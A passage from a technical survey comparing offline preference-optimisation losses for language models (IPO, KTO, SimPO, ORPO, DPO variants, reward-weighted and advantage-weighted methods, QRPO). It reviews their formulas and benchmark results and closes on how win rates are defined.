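Papers define the constant in the IPO loss differently, so a value copied from one paper can set a different target in another paper's loss. Tang and colleagues use $(\beta\rho_\theta-1)^2$, which puts the target at $\rho_\theta=1/\beta$. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses $\big(\rho_\theta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which halves the target. Agarwal and colleagues use $(\rho_\theta-\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is itself the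 target. A constant of 0.1 therefore means a target of 10, 5 or 0.1. At these targets, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about 22,000, 148 or 1.1 times what they are under the reference policy.

"SLiC" has two meanings as well. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss of the original method, SLiC-HF, as

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x)$$

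where $\delta$ is the target margin and $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a response from the reference policy. No reference probabilities appear in the margin, and the last term, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, holds the policy in place. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), other researchers soon divided the policy's probabilities by the reference policy's, which turned SLiC into the hinge version of DPO in the table above.

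### KTO: one response at a time

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from unpaired ratings such as a thumbs down, which DPO can't use. It compares the response's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ with a common reference point $z$:

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}-\lambda_w\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta-z) & \text{if the response is good}\\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma(z-\hat r_\theta) & \text{if the response is bad}\end{cases}$$

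The reference point is $\beta$ times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This is roughly the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, so a good response needs a higher reward than average. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ let a developer compensate for having many more ratings of one kind. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) prints the second case with a plus sign. This must be a slip, because training would then make bad responses more likely.

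KTO also gives less weight than DPO to surprising labels. Its loss is steepest when $\hat r_\theta=z$, with a slope of 0.25, and the slope falls to about 0.05 when the implicit reward is 3 above or below $z$. A response that raters liked but the policy scores very low therefore has little effect on training, whereas DPO gives a pair that it ranks wrongly by 3 a weight of 0.95. KTO's low weight on such cases helps if they are rating errors, but hurts if they are the hard examples.

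Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels out the effect of the prompt's difficulty. KTO also loses this correction by working without pairs, because its reference point is an average over many prompts.

Liao and colleagues trained four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. They used length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. KTO scored 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points below DPO on all four models, so a developer who already has pairs has little reason to split them up for KTO. But because the data came in pairs, the results are weak evidence of how well KTO works on single ratings, which DPO can't use.

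### SimPO: no reference policy

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead.

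The average matters because a sum of log-probabilities falls with every extra token. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −160, and the rejected one has 50 tokens and a total of −50. The totals favour the rejected response by 110, but the averages, −0.8 and −1.0, favour the chosen one. With $\beta=2$ the chosen response leads by 0.4. With $\gamma=1$ this is 0.6 short of the required margin, so the pair keeps a fairly large weight in training. Once the lead exceeds $\gamma$, the logistic loss still falls slightly as the lead grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at its target.

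Liao and colleagues point out that DPO has a margin of this kind too. When the reference probabilities are moved to the end of the DPO loss, they take the place of $\gamma$, with a value of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$. The margin in DPO therefore varies from pair to pair, depending on how the starting model ranked the two responses, whereas SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

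Training without a reference policy takes less time and memory. Liao and colleagues measured 6.2 hours for SimPO against nearly 8 for DPO, with peak memory use of about 62% of the GPUs' capacity instead of 82%. Storing DPO's reference probabilities in advance would remove part of that difference. But nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a low learning rate and a short run have to.

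### ORPO: fine-tuning and preferences in one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) starts from a pretrained model and does supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. Let $p(y)$ be the response's probability averaged over its length, that is, the exponential of its mean log-probability per token. The odds of the response are $\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, and the loss is

$$-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

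The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. The second rewards the policy for giving the chosen response higher odds than the rejected one. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.41.

Gorbatovski and colleagues doubted that merging fine-tuning with preference training helps. When written out, ORPO's odds-ratio term already contains $-\log p(y_w)$, so the separate fine-tuning term may be redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback. The single stage was ORPO's main attraction, but the original one-stage loss reached a length-controlled win rate of only 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Fine-tuning first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone reached 24.1%, about level with DPO at 23.4%. Keeping the fine-tuning term in that later stage lowered the result to 13.4%.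 They also multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient $\beta$, which the original loss lacks, and tuning it added another 3.5 points in their main set-up.

### Does the choice matter?

Tang and colleagues compared six loss functions on summarisation, using the judgements of an 11-billion-parameter preference model as ground truth. They trained with each loss at a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps and tested the policy every 2,000. For every loss, as the policy moved away from its starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. All six reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences from the starting policy. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ near 1 and most of the others with $\beta$ near 10, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. In a second test, with Google's PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again generally performed about equally well, and the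 choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a less neutral conclusion. They prove a bound on how far the trained policy can be from the best policy the data support. The bound is tighter when the data cover the best policy's responses well and when the loss curves strongly around its minimum. Curvature matters because two very different policies can have almost the same loss where the curve is flat. The squared loss curves equally everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens as the margin grows.

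Their experiment used a 770-million-parameter T5 model, the Reddit summaries and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge. Performance under both losses improved at a similar rate at first. Under the logistic loss it peaked at around 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under the squared loss it held steady. By the end of training, $\rho_\theta$ averaged about 73 under the logistic loss and under 5 under the squared loss. The runs lasted 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each, so the logistic peak came after roughly one pass over the data, which is about where many developers stop. This fits the results of Tang and colleagues, who compared peaks. The squared loss seems to be safer when training runs too long, but there is little sign that it reaches a better policy. Agarwal and colleagues also tried both losses without the reference policy. Under the squared loss, the summaries became slightly but consistently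 worse, which is evidence against SimPO's simplification, at least on this task.

The most thorough comparison comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who spent about 651 GPU-days on eight losses. They gave most of them at least six values of $\beta$ and up to four learning rates, and put ORPO through the same separate fine-tuning stage as the rest. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight had win rates between 90% and 93%. Larger differences appeared when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests:

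| Loss | How it treats a pair | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | compares the two responses | 21.5% |
| ORPO, two-stage | compares the two responses | 20.9% |
| IPO | compares the two responses | 19.1% |
| DPO | compares the two responses | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | scores each response separately | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | scores each response separately | 15.2% |
| NCA | scores each response separately | 15.1% |
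| ASFT | scores each response separately | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | does not use pairs | 2.6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to two points, so the top four are hard to tell apart. Every loss improves the fine-tuned model by far more than the difference between the best loss and the worst.

The four losses that compare responses all ranked above the four that score them separately, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into a top four and a bottom four, so a random ranking would produce this split with a probability of 1 in 70. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that losses with separate scores keep raising good scores and lowering bad ones on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, which uses up capacity it needs for harder pairs. They found no consistent gap with 3-billion-parameter models, and they attribute this to the summaries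 being too easy and UltraFeedback too hard for a model of that size. They proposed that explanation after seeing the results, and it needs further tests.

SimPER, a loss from 2025 with no $\beta$ or $\gamma$ to tune, subtracts the chosen response's length-averaged probability from the rejected one's. Although it scores each response separately, it beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on all four models in the AlpacaEval 2 tests by Liao and colleagues.

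Even Gorbatovski and colleagues did not tune all methods equally. On Llama 3.1 8B, they tried only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$ for SimPO, which still scored highest on Arena-Hard. The best $\beta$ they found for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, far below the 0.1 that Zephyr made popular.

### Two proposals from 2026

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose GANPO in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*. They argue that token probabilities are a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens but mean nearly the same thing. GANPO therefore compares the models' internal states. Two small additional networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish the policy's final-layer states from the reference policy's, one for chosen responses and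 one for rejected responses. The policy learns to make these states indistinguishable. GANPO adds the discriminators' signal to an existing loss such as DPO or SimPO.

| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.7% | 33.9% |
| SimPO | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.7% | 50.5% |

GANPO does better in all four comparisons without making the answers longer, but the gains are only 0.7 to 2.2 points, and Jiang and colleagues give no margins of error. Gorbatovski and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.8 points for a single policy on this benchmark. GANPO adds about 4 to 5% to DPO's training time and 34 to 50% to SimPO's, partly because it brings back the reference policy that SimPO removed. Its clearest benefit may be at high sampling temperatures. On IFEval, which checks whether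 responses obey instructions that a program can verify, the DPO model's accuracy fell by nearly 20% between temperatures 0 and 1, while the GANPO model's fell much less.

The DPO baseline was probably weak. Jiang and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ throughout and report no search over other values. Liao and colleagues, who tried three values of $\beta$, got 40.3% from DPO with the same Llama model, eight points more than the 32.3% in the table. Other differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gap, but it is about five times GANPO's gain over DPO on that model.

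RMiPO, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, keeps SimPO's loss but sets $\gamma$ separately for each pair. It measures how much the prompt raises the log-probability of each response compared with the response on its own. A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so the prompt adds little. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's figure minus the rejected one's. The margin is then

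$$\gamma=0.3+1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\Delta)}$$

A pair with $\Delta=0$ has to reach a margin of 1.6, while a pair with $\Delta=3$ needs only 0.37, so training concentrates on pairs the policy does not yet separate clearly.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMiPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 38.1%, 32.1% and 26.8%. Against the best rival on each of the four models, usually SimPER, RMiPO ranged from 0.8 points behind to 0.6 points ahead. Changing the two bounds on $\gamma$ moved its result on the Llama model between 47.5% and 50.4%, a wider range than its largest lead over the best rival. The bounds come from the values that earlier researchers searched when tuning SimPO, so the claim that RMiPO needs no tuning is only partly true.

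Liao and colleagues tuned their baselines only within narrow ranges. The lowest $\beta$ they tried for DPO was 0.01, above the best values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. For IPO, their settings allowed a target of at most 50, while Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with a target of 500. A target that high leaves little of the restraint that motivated IPO. Both teams fine-tuned Mistral 7B in a similar way and then trained it on UltraFeedback. SimPO scored 21.5% in one study and 23.1% in the other, whereas IPO scored 11.8% with the narrow search and 24.5% with the wide one. Another reason for doubt is that the appendix by Liao and colleagues lists DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct at 20.3% "without length normalisation", against 26.8% in the main results, although DPO never normalises by length. This unexplained difference of 6.5 points is larger than RMiPO's lead over SimPO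 on any of the four models.

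## Offline training with a separate reward model

A developer can also fit a reward model to the fixed feedback, use it to score a fixed set of responses, and train the policy on the scored responses. The reward model is the same as in two-stage RLHF, but the policy generates nothing during training. There is therefore no PPO loop to tune, and the reward model can score every response once, in advance. Methods of this kind differ in how they use the scores in the loss.

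### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared three simple ways of using scores. They subtracted the dataset's mean score from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation, so an average response scores 0.

Filtering trains only on responses whose score $R$ exceeds a threshold $t$:

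$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } R(x,y)>t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on a smaller dataset. Hu and colleagues set $t=0$, so their policy trained only on the above-average responses.

Reward-weighted regression, which comes from a 2007 paper on robot control, keeps every response but gives better ones more influence:

$$\text{loss}=-\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

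The exponential comes from the formula for the best policy, $\pi^*$. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) minimise the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, which amounts to maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over responses from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, but an average over the reference policy's responses gives the same result if each response has the weight $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

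$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Apart from the factor $Z(x)$, this is reward-weighted regression. The argument requires responses from the reference policy, which many datasets don't contain. The weights are also always positive. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that even poor samples therefore pull the model towards them, though more weakly than good ones.

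Filtering and weighting can also be justified as maximising a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) shows this for weighting by a non-negative reward, and treats filtering as the case where every weight is 0 or 1. The bound is tight only when the policy is identical to the one that produced the data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a similar bound for training on correct answers alone, and notes that it loosens as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

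In conditioning, developers include the reward model's score $R$ in the prompt. The policy trains on every response, good or bad, with the ordinary loss $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,R)$, so it learns what responses with each score look like. When people use the model, the developer fills in a high score. Hu and colleagues used 5.0, although most of their training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5, so the policy had to extrapolate. Given a question about how to improve time management, the policy produced a numbered list of advice with a score of 5.0, replied "What kinds of things do you need to do?" with a score of 0, and produced a garbled request for Python code with a score of −5.0.

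### Weighting by advantage

A single threshold for all prompts ignores how hard each prompt is. A good answer to a difficult question may score below average, while a lazy answer to an easy one scores above it. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, instead compare each response with what the reference policy would be expected to score on the same prompt. The difference is the advantage:

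$$A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

To estimate $V(x)$, they freeze the reference policy and add a small network that predicts a reward from the policy's internal representation of the prompt. They train this network on the scores of responses that the reference policy generates for a small set of validation prompts. This requires some sampling from the reference policy before training, but none from the policy being trained.

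Their method, A-LoL (Advantage-Leftover Lunch), changes the parameters in the direction

$$A(x,y)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The ratio is an importance weight. It is needed because the objective averages over the trained policy's responses, while the data represent the reference policy's. If a response has become 10% more probable than it was under the reference policy, it counts 10% more. For a long response, the ratio is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can vary widely, so A-LoL clips it to a narrow range around 1. One variant clips a separate ratio for each token, another sets the ratio to 1, and a third replaces it with a KL penalty.

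A-LoL drops every response with a negative advantage. Baheti and colleagues reason that such responses may not help the policy improve on the reference policy, and they found that the responses with the lowest advantages were often bad data. Keeping these responses would also give the loss negative weights, which leave it with no lower limit, as in unlikelihood training. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove that this problem disappears if the importance weight can shrink to zero along with the response's probability, but remains if the weight has a positive floor. A-LoL's clipping keeps the weight from falling below $1-\epsilon$, so A-LoL could not safely keep the negative examples.

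Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, trains on bad responses as well as good ones. Good responses get a weight of 1, and bad ones get a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce them. They tested it with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem from the starting model and a reward of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy. The best results came when correct solutions made up only 10 to 20% of the effective training data. These conditions suit learning from mistakes unusually well. The labels contain almost no errors, and the mistakes are the model's own, which makes them more useful to unlearn than mistakes it would never make.

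### Matching differences in reward

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) keep DPO's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ but replace the preference label with a number from the reward model. Their method, distilled DPO or d-DPO, minimises

$$\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

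If the reward model scores one response 2 points above the other, training widens the gap between their implicit rewards until it is also 2. DPO has no such limit on pairs with a single label, but IPO does. Fisch and colleagues show that IPO is a special case of their loss, with a reward of 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one.

They also prove that the policy with the lowest loss maximises the regularised objective for the same reward, whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the pairs cover every possible response, so d-DPO has the same coverage problem as DPO. The problem is easier to fix in d-DPO, because the reward model can score any two responses without human labels. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, since users never run it.

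*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also trains on pairs with a score for each response, while Zhang and colleagues match preference probabilities instead of reward differences.

### The same three responses under each method

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 0 and −1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains each response once. The reference policy's expected reward is one third, so the advantages are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. The table shows how strongly each method raises or lowers the log-probability of each response at the start of training.

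| Method | A (reward 2) | B (reward 0) | C (reward −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, threshold 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-weighted regression, $\beta=1$ | 7.4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Reward-weighted regression, $\beta=5$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Conditioning | 1, with "2" in the prompt | 1, with "0" in the prompt | 1, with "−1" in the prompt |
| A-LoL | 1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| d-DPO, all three pairs | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |

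The d-DPO row omits a constant factor, so d-DPO's first step is proportional to the advantages, including the negative ones, even though the method never estimates $V(x)$. This is safe because the squared loss stops pushing on C once the gaps between implicit rewards reach their targets.

If the policy could fit the data perfectly, filtering and A-LoL would put all the probability on A. With $\beta=1$, reward-weighted regression and d-DPO would both end at $\pi^*$, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With $\beta=5$, reward-weighted regression would end at 45%, 30% and 25%, close to where it started. Conditioning would produce A whenever the prompt contains a score of 2.

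### Why filtering and weighting can make a model worse

Hu and colleagues used $\beta=5$. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples, and trained a reward model of the same size on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and similar data from the Open Assistant project. The reward model scored about 100,000 responses from the data used in those two stages. PPO used the same prompts. The team tested all the models on 160 prompts. GPT-4 compared the five answers to each prompt side by side and graded each answer from 1 to 10.

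| Method | Average GPT-4 score | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only (starting model) | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditioning | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditioning matched PPO with about 9% of the computation, although the team had not fully optimised its PPO system. Filtering and weighting both scored below the model they started from, and weighting came last on every measure. The result for filtering is uncertain, because people who ranked the same answers put it above the starting model, and it also came out above when the team converted GPT-4's scores to ranks.

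The sample answers suggest that answer length was one cause. Asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more as automation spreads, the weighted model answered only "Technological progress". The starting model wrote one short sentence, the filtered model two, the conditioned model a paragraph, and PPO a long list. The human raters looked for rich content, clarity and a friendly tone, and did not check whether answers were true, so very short answers were bound to do badly. The fine-tuning data included large academic collections with many such answers, and the weighted model was trained on them again.

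The weights did little to prevent this. With $\beta=5$ and most scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the weights ranged only from about 0.6 to 1.65, so the policy came close to imitating the whole dataset, apparently including responses that raters had rejected. A smaller $\beta$ might have done better, but the team reports no other value. Conditioning trained on the same responses, but it linked the poor ones to low scores, which were then left out of the prompt.

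Later experiments point to a more general cause, which is that imitation helps only if the responses are better than what the policy already writes. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fine-tuned two models on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, which they describe as worse than the models' own. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 18.1% to 9.8% for a Llama 8B model and from 27.2% to 13.4% for Mistral 7B. When the Llama model instead trained on responses from a stronger model, its win rate rose to 23.0%. Imitation also helped in Baheti and colleagues' experiments, where the starting model's average reward was 44.7, below the 50.3 of the dataset's chosen responses. Plain fine-tuning on chosen responses raised the model's average reward to 51.9.

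Losses that compare two responses are less affected by this problem, because traits that both responses share, such as being short or badly formatted, largely cancel out.

Du and colleagues revived reward weighting in 2025 with VAR, which also estimates $Z(x)$. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained with VAR had an average win rate of 71% on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 49% when trained with DPO. The two methods were much closer on general chat benchmarks, where VAR scored 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.8% on Arena-Hard, and DPO scored 8.7% and 8.6%. On a 3-billion-parameter model, VAR took 42 minutes per pass over the data, while GRPO, an online method related to PPO, took almost three hours and reached a slightly higher reward.

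It is unclear how much of this comes from the rewards. VAR estimates $Z(x)$ by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the responses in the current batch, but only one of those responses answers the prompt $x$. The reference policy gives the others a negligible probability unless they are very short, so the average usually consists almost entirely of the term for the response to $x$. Dividing by this average then cancels that response's reward, which removes the weighting that the method is named for.

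### A-LoL beside DPO

Baheti and colleagues compared twelve methods on Anthropic's dialogues, running each three times from a LLaMA 7B model that had already been trained on the same data. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored the training responses, and a larger one from the same project scored the final policies. GPT-4 and human raters then compared the best policies' responses with the dataset's chosen responses. A-LoL used only the chosen responses and discarded about a third of them because they had negative advantage.

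| Method | Average reward | Average length | Win rate on helpfulness, GPT-4 | Win rate on helpfulness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 | 24.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 51.9 | 43.3 | – | – |
| Weighting by the raw reward | 54.8 | 42.7 | – | – |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 | 41.2% | 47.8% |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| A-LoL, ratio for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 | 54.7% | 49.3% |
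| A-LoL, KL penalty | 57.9 | 44.0 | 45.4% | 48.9% |
| PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 | – | – |

DPO had the highest average reward, but its results varied more between runs and its responses were over 50% longer than A-LoL's. GPT-4 clearly preferred A-LoL. Human raters also leaned toward A-LoL, but 127 to 138 comparisons per method are too few to tell whether it beats DPO. Most of A-LoL's gain over simpler weighting comes from the advantage, since A-LoL still reached 56.4 without the importance weight. The PPO runs ended up producing very short, safe replies, so they are weak evidence of how PPO performs when it is well tuned.

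A-LoL and DPO also did not use quite the same feedback. A-LoL's reward models came from Open Assistant, which had its own preference data, while DPO used only the pairs from Anthropic. A-LoL may therefore have benefited from judgements that were not in DPO's data.

### What scores make possible

A reward model scores each response separately, so these methods, except d-DPO, don't need pairs of responses. They can also combine several rewards. When a rater must choose between a safer reply and a more engaging one, the label fixes the trade-off between safety and engagement. With a separate score for each, a developer can change their weights without collecting new labels.

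Baheti and colleagues tried this with Reddit replies, for which they had no preference pairs. They trained a dialogue model with 355 million parameters, using as the reward the sum of five scores between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, likelihood of upvotes and variety of wording. On 88,000 upvoted replies, the best A-LoL variant raised the total from 2.93 to 3.28. On 87,000 downvoted replies, it raised the total from 2.87 to 3.18 after discarding 48% of them for negative advantage. Training on downvoted replies with A-LoL therefore scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on upvoted ones. However, the total can hide weak individual scores, as with PPO, which learned generic replies that did well on fluency, safety and variety of wording but not on engagement or likelihood of upvotes.

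Matrenok and colleagues found a way to fit $\pi^*$ from single scored responses. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, which cancels only when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Their method, QRPO, replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. For the reference policy's own responses, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like, so the sum becomes a simple integral:

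$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

QRPO then minimises $\big(q-\beta\log Z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, the target probability of a response that beats everything the reference policy writes is ten times its probability under that policy. The target is 3.7 times the reference probability for a response at the 90th percentile, and about one fifteenth of it for a median response. Estimating the quantiles requires some responses from the reference policy before training, but one to three per prompt were enough in the main experiments.

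The team trained 225 models with each of four methods. All four methods got their feedback from a separate reward model, ArmoRM, which supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO. When run offline, as it was here, REBEL has the same loss as d-DPO. Magpie-Air is the dataset with responses from a stronger model.

| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
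|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every row, but its lead over SimPO was under 3 points. REBEL never clearly beat DPO, so knowing how much better one response is seems to have helped little beyond knowing which is better. On programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO averaged 32.7%, DPO 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. Some of these runs used new responses, written by the starting model and scored by the reward model, instead of the dataset's, and most methods did best this way on UltraFeedback.

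Matrenok and colleagues also report that QRPO and REBEL are less biased towards long responses than DPO and SimPO, and suggest that turning scores into preferences loses ArmoRM's correction for length. Their evidence is strongest for the Llama model on Magpie-Air. On UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate with QRPO was 65.6% before adjusting for response length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its answers had become much longer.

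### Errors in the reward model

In offline training, the policy can't search for new responses that the reward model overrates, because the reward model scores only a fixed set. The policy still learns from any wrong scores on that set. Du and colleagues stopped training on Anthropic's dialogues because the reward models for them often scored the rejected response above the chosen one. They switched to OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter biases such as a preference for length, and a reward model trained on it. They also used that reward model for part of their evaluation, which would hide any errors the policy had learned from it.

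Fisch and colleagues tested how skewed preference data affect training. They trained a reward model on the Reddit summaries, treated its scores as the true rewards and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, compared with 61% in the full data. DPO and IPO trained directly on each set, while d-DPO first fitted a new reward model to it. d-DPO achieved a significantly higher true reward than DPO or IPO in the sets where the longer summary won at most half the time. It also beat both where the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

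On the sets that favoured short summaries, they did better still by using five reward models, each fitted to a subset with a different length bias. For each batch, the policy matches whichever of the five is closest to its current implicit rewards, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In theory, this protects the policy against the worst case among the five. In practice, the closest model often had the opposite bias to the training data, so the two biases partly offset each other.

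On Anthropic's helpfulness data, to which the team added no bias, the advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, d-DPO beat the fine-tuned model 65.6% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2%. In direct comparisons, d-DPO and DPO each won 48.2%. The five-model version beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%. A separate reward model therefore helped most when the data had a known flaw, and the five-model version depended on knowing the flaw. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model, which did not target length, brought no improvement.

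## What a win rate measures

In Fisch and colleagues' experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data, d-DPO had a slightly higher win rate than DPO against the fine-tuned model, but the two methods tied when the judge compared them directly. The gap may be noise, but even win rates measured without noise can show this pattern. A policy's win rate depends on the prompts, the reference responses and the judge.

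### The definition

The win rate averages the judge's preference probability $P(y\succ y_0\mid x)$ over prompts $x$, the policy's responses $y$ and reference responses $y_0$ from a source $p_0$, with a tie counting as half a win. A more general version first applies an increasing function $h$ to the probability:

$$\mathrm{WinRate}_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y_0\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

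The ordinary win rate has $h(P)=P$. Another useful choice is the log-odds, $h(P)=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 99% on a prompt counts as a gain of 9 points under the ordinary win rate, but under the log-odds it counts as much as going from 50% to about 92%.

### The argument that only win rate will do

Zhang and Ranganath ask which evaluations make sense when preference data are the only information about quality. They impose two conditions.

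Preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the policy and the reference each have one fixed response. A policy response that the judge prefers more often must then get a higher score. Formally, the score must be $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to the reference's, and $h$ is some strictly increasing function.

Prevalence-consistency requires that if a policy behaves like one model 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its score is 0.7 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of reference responses.

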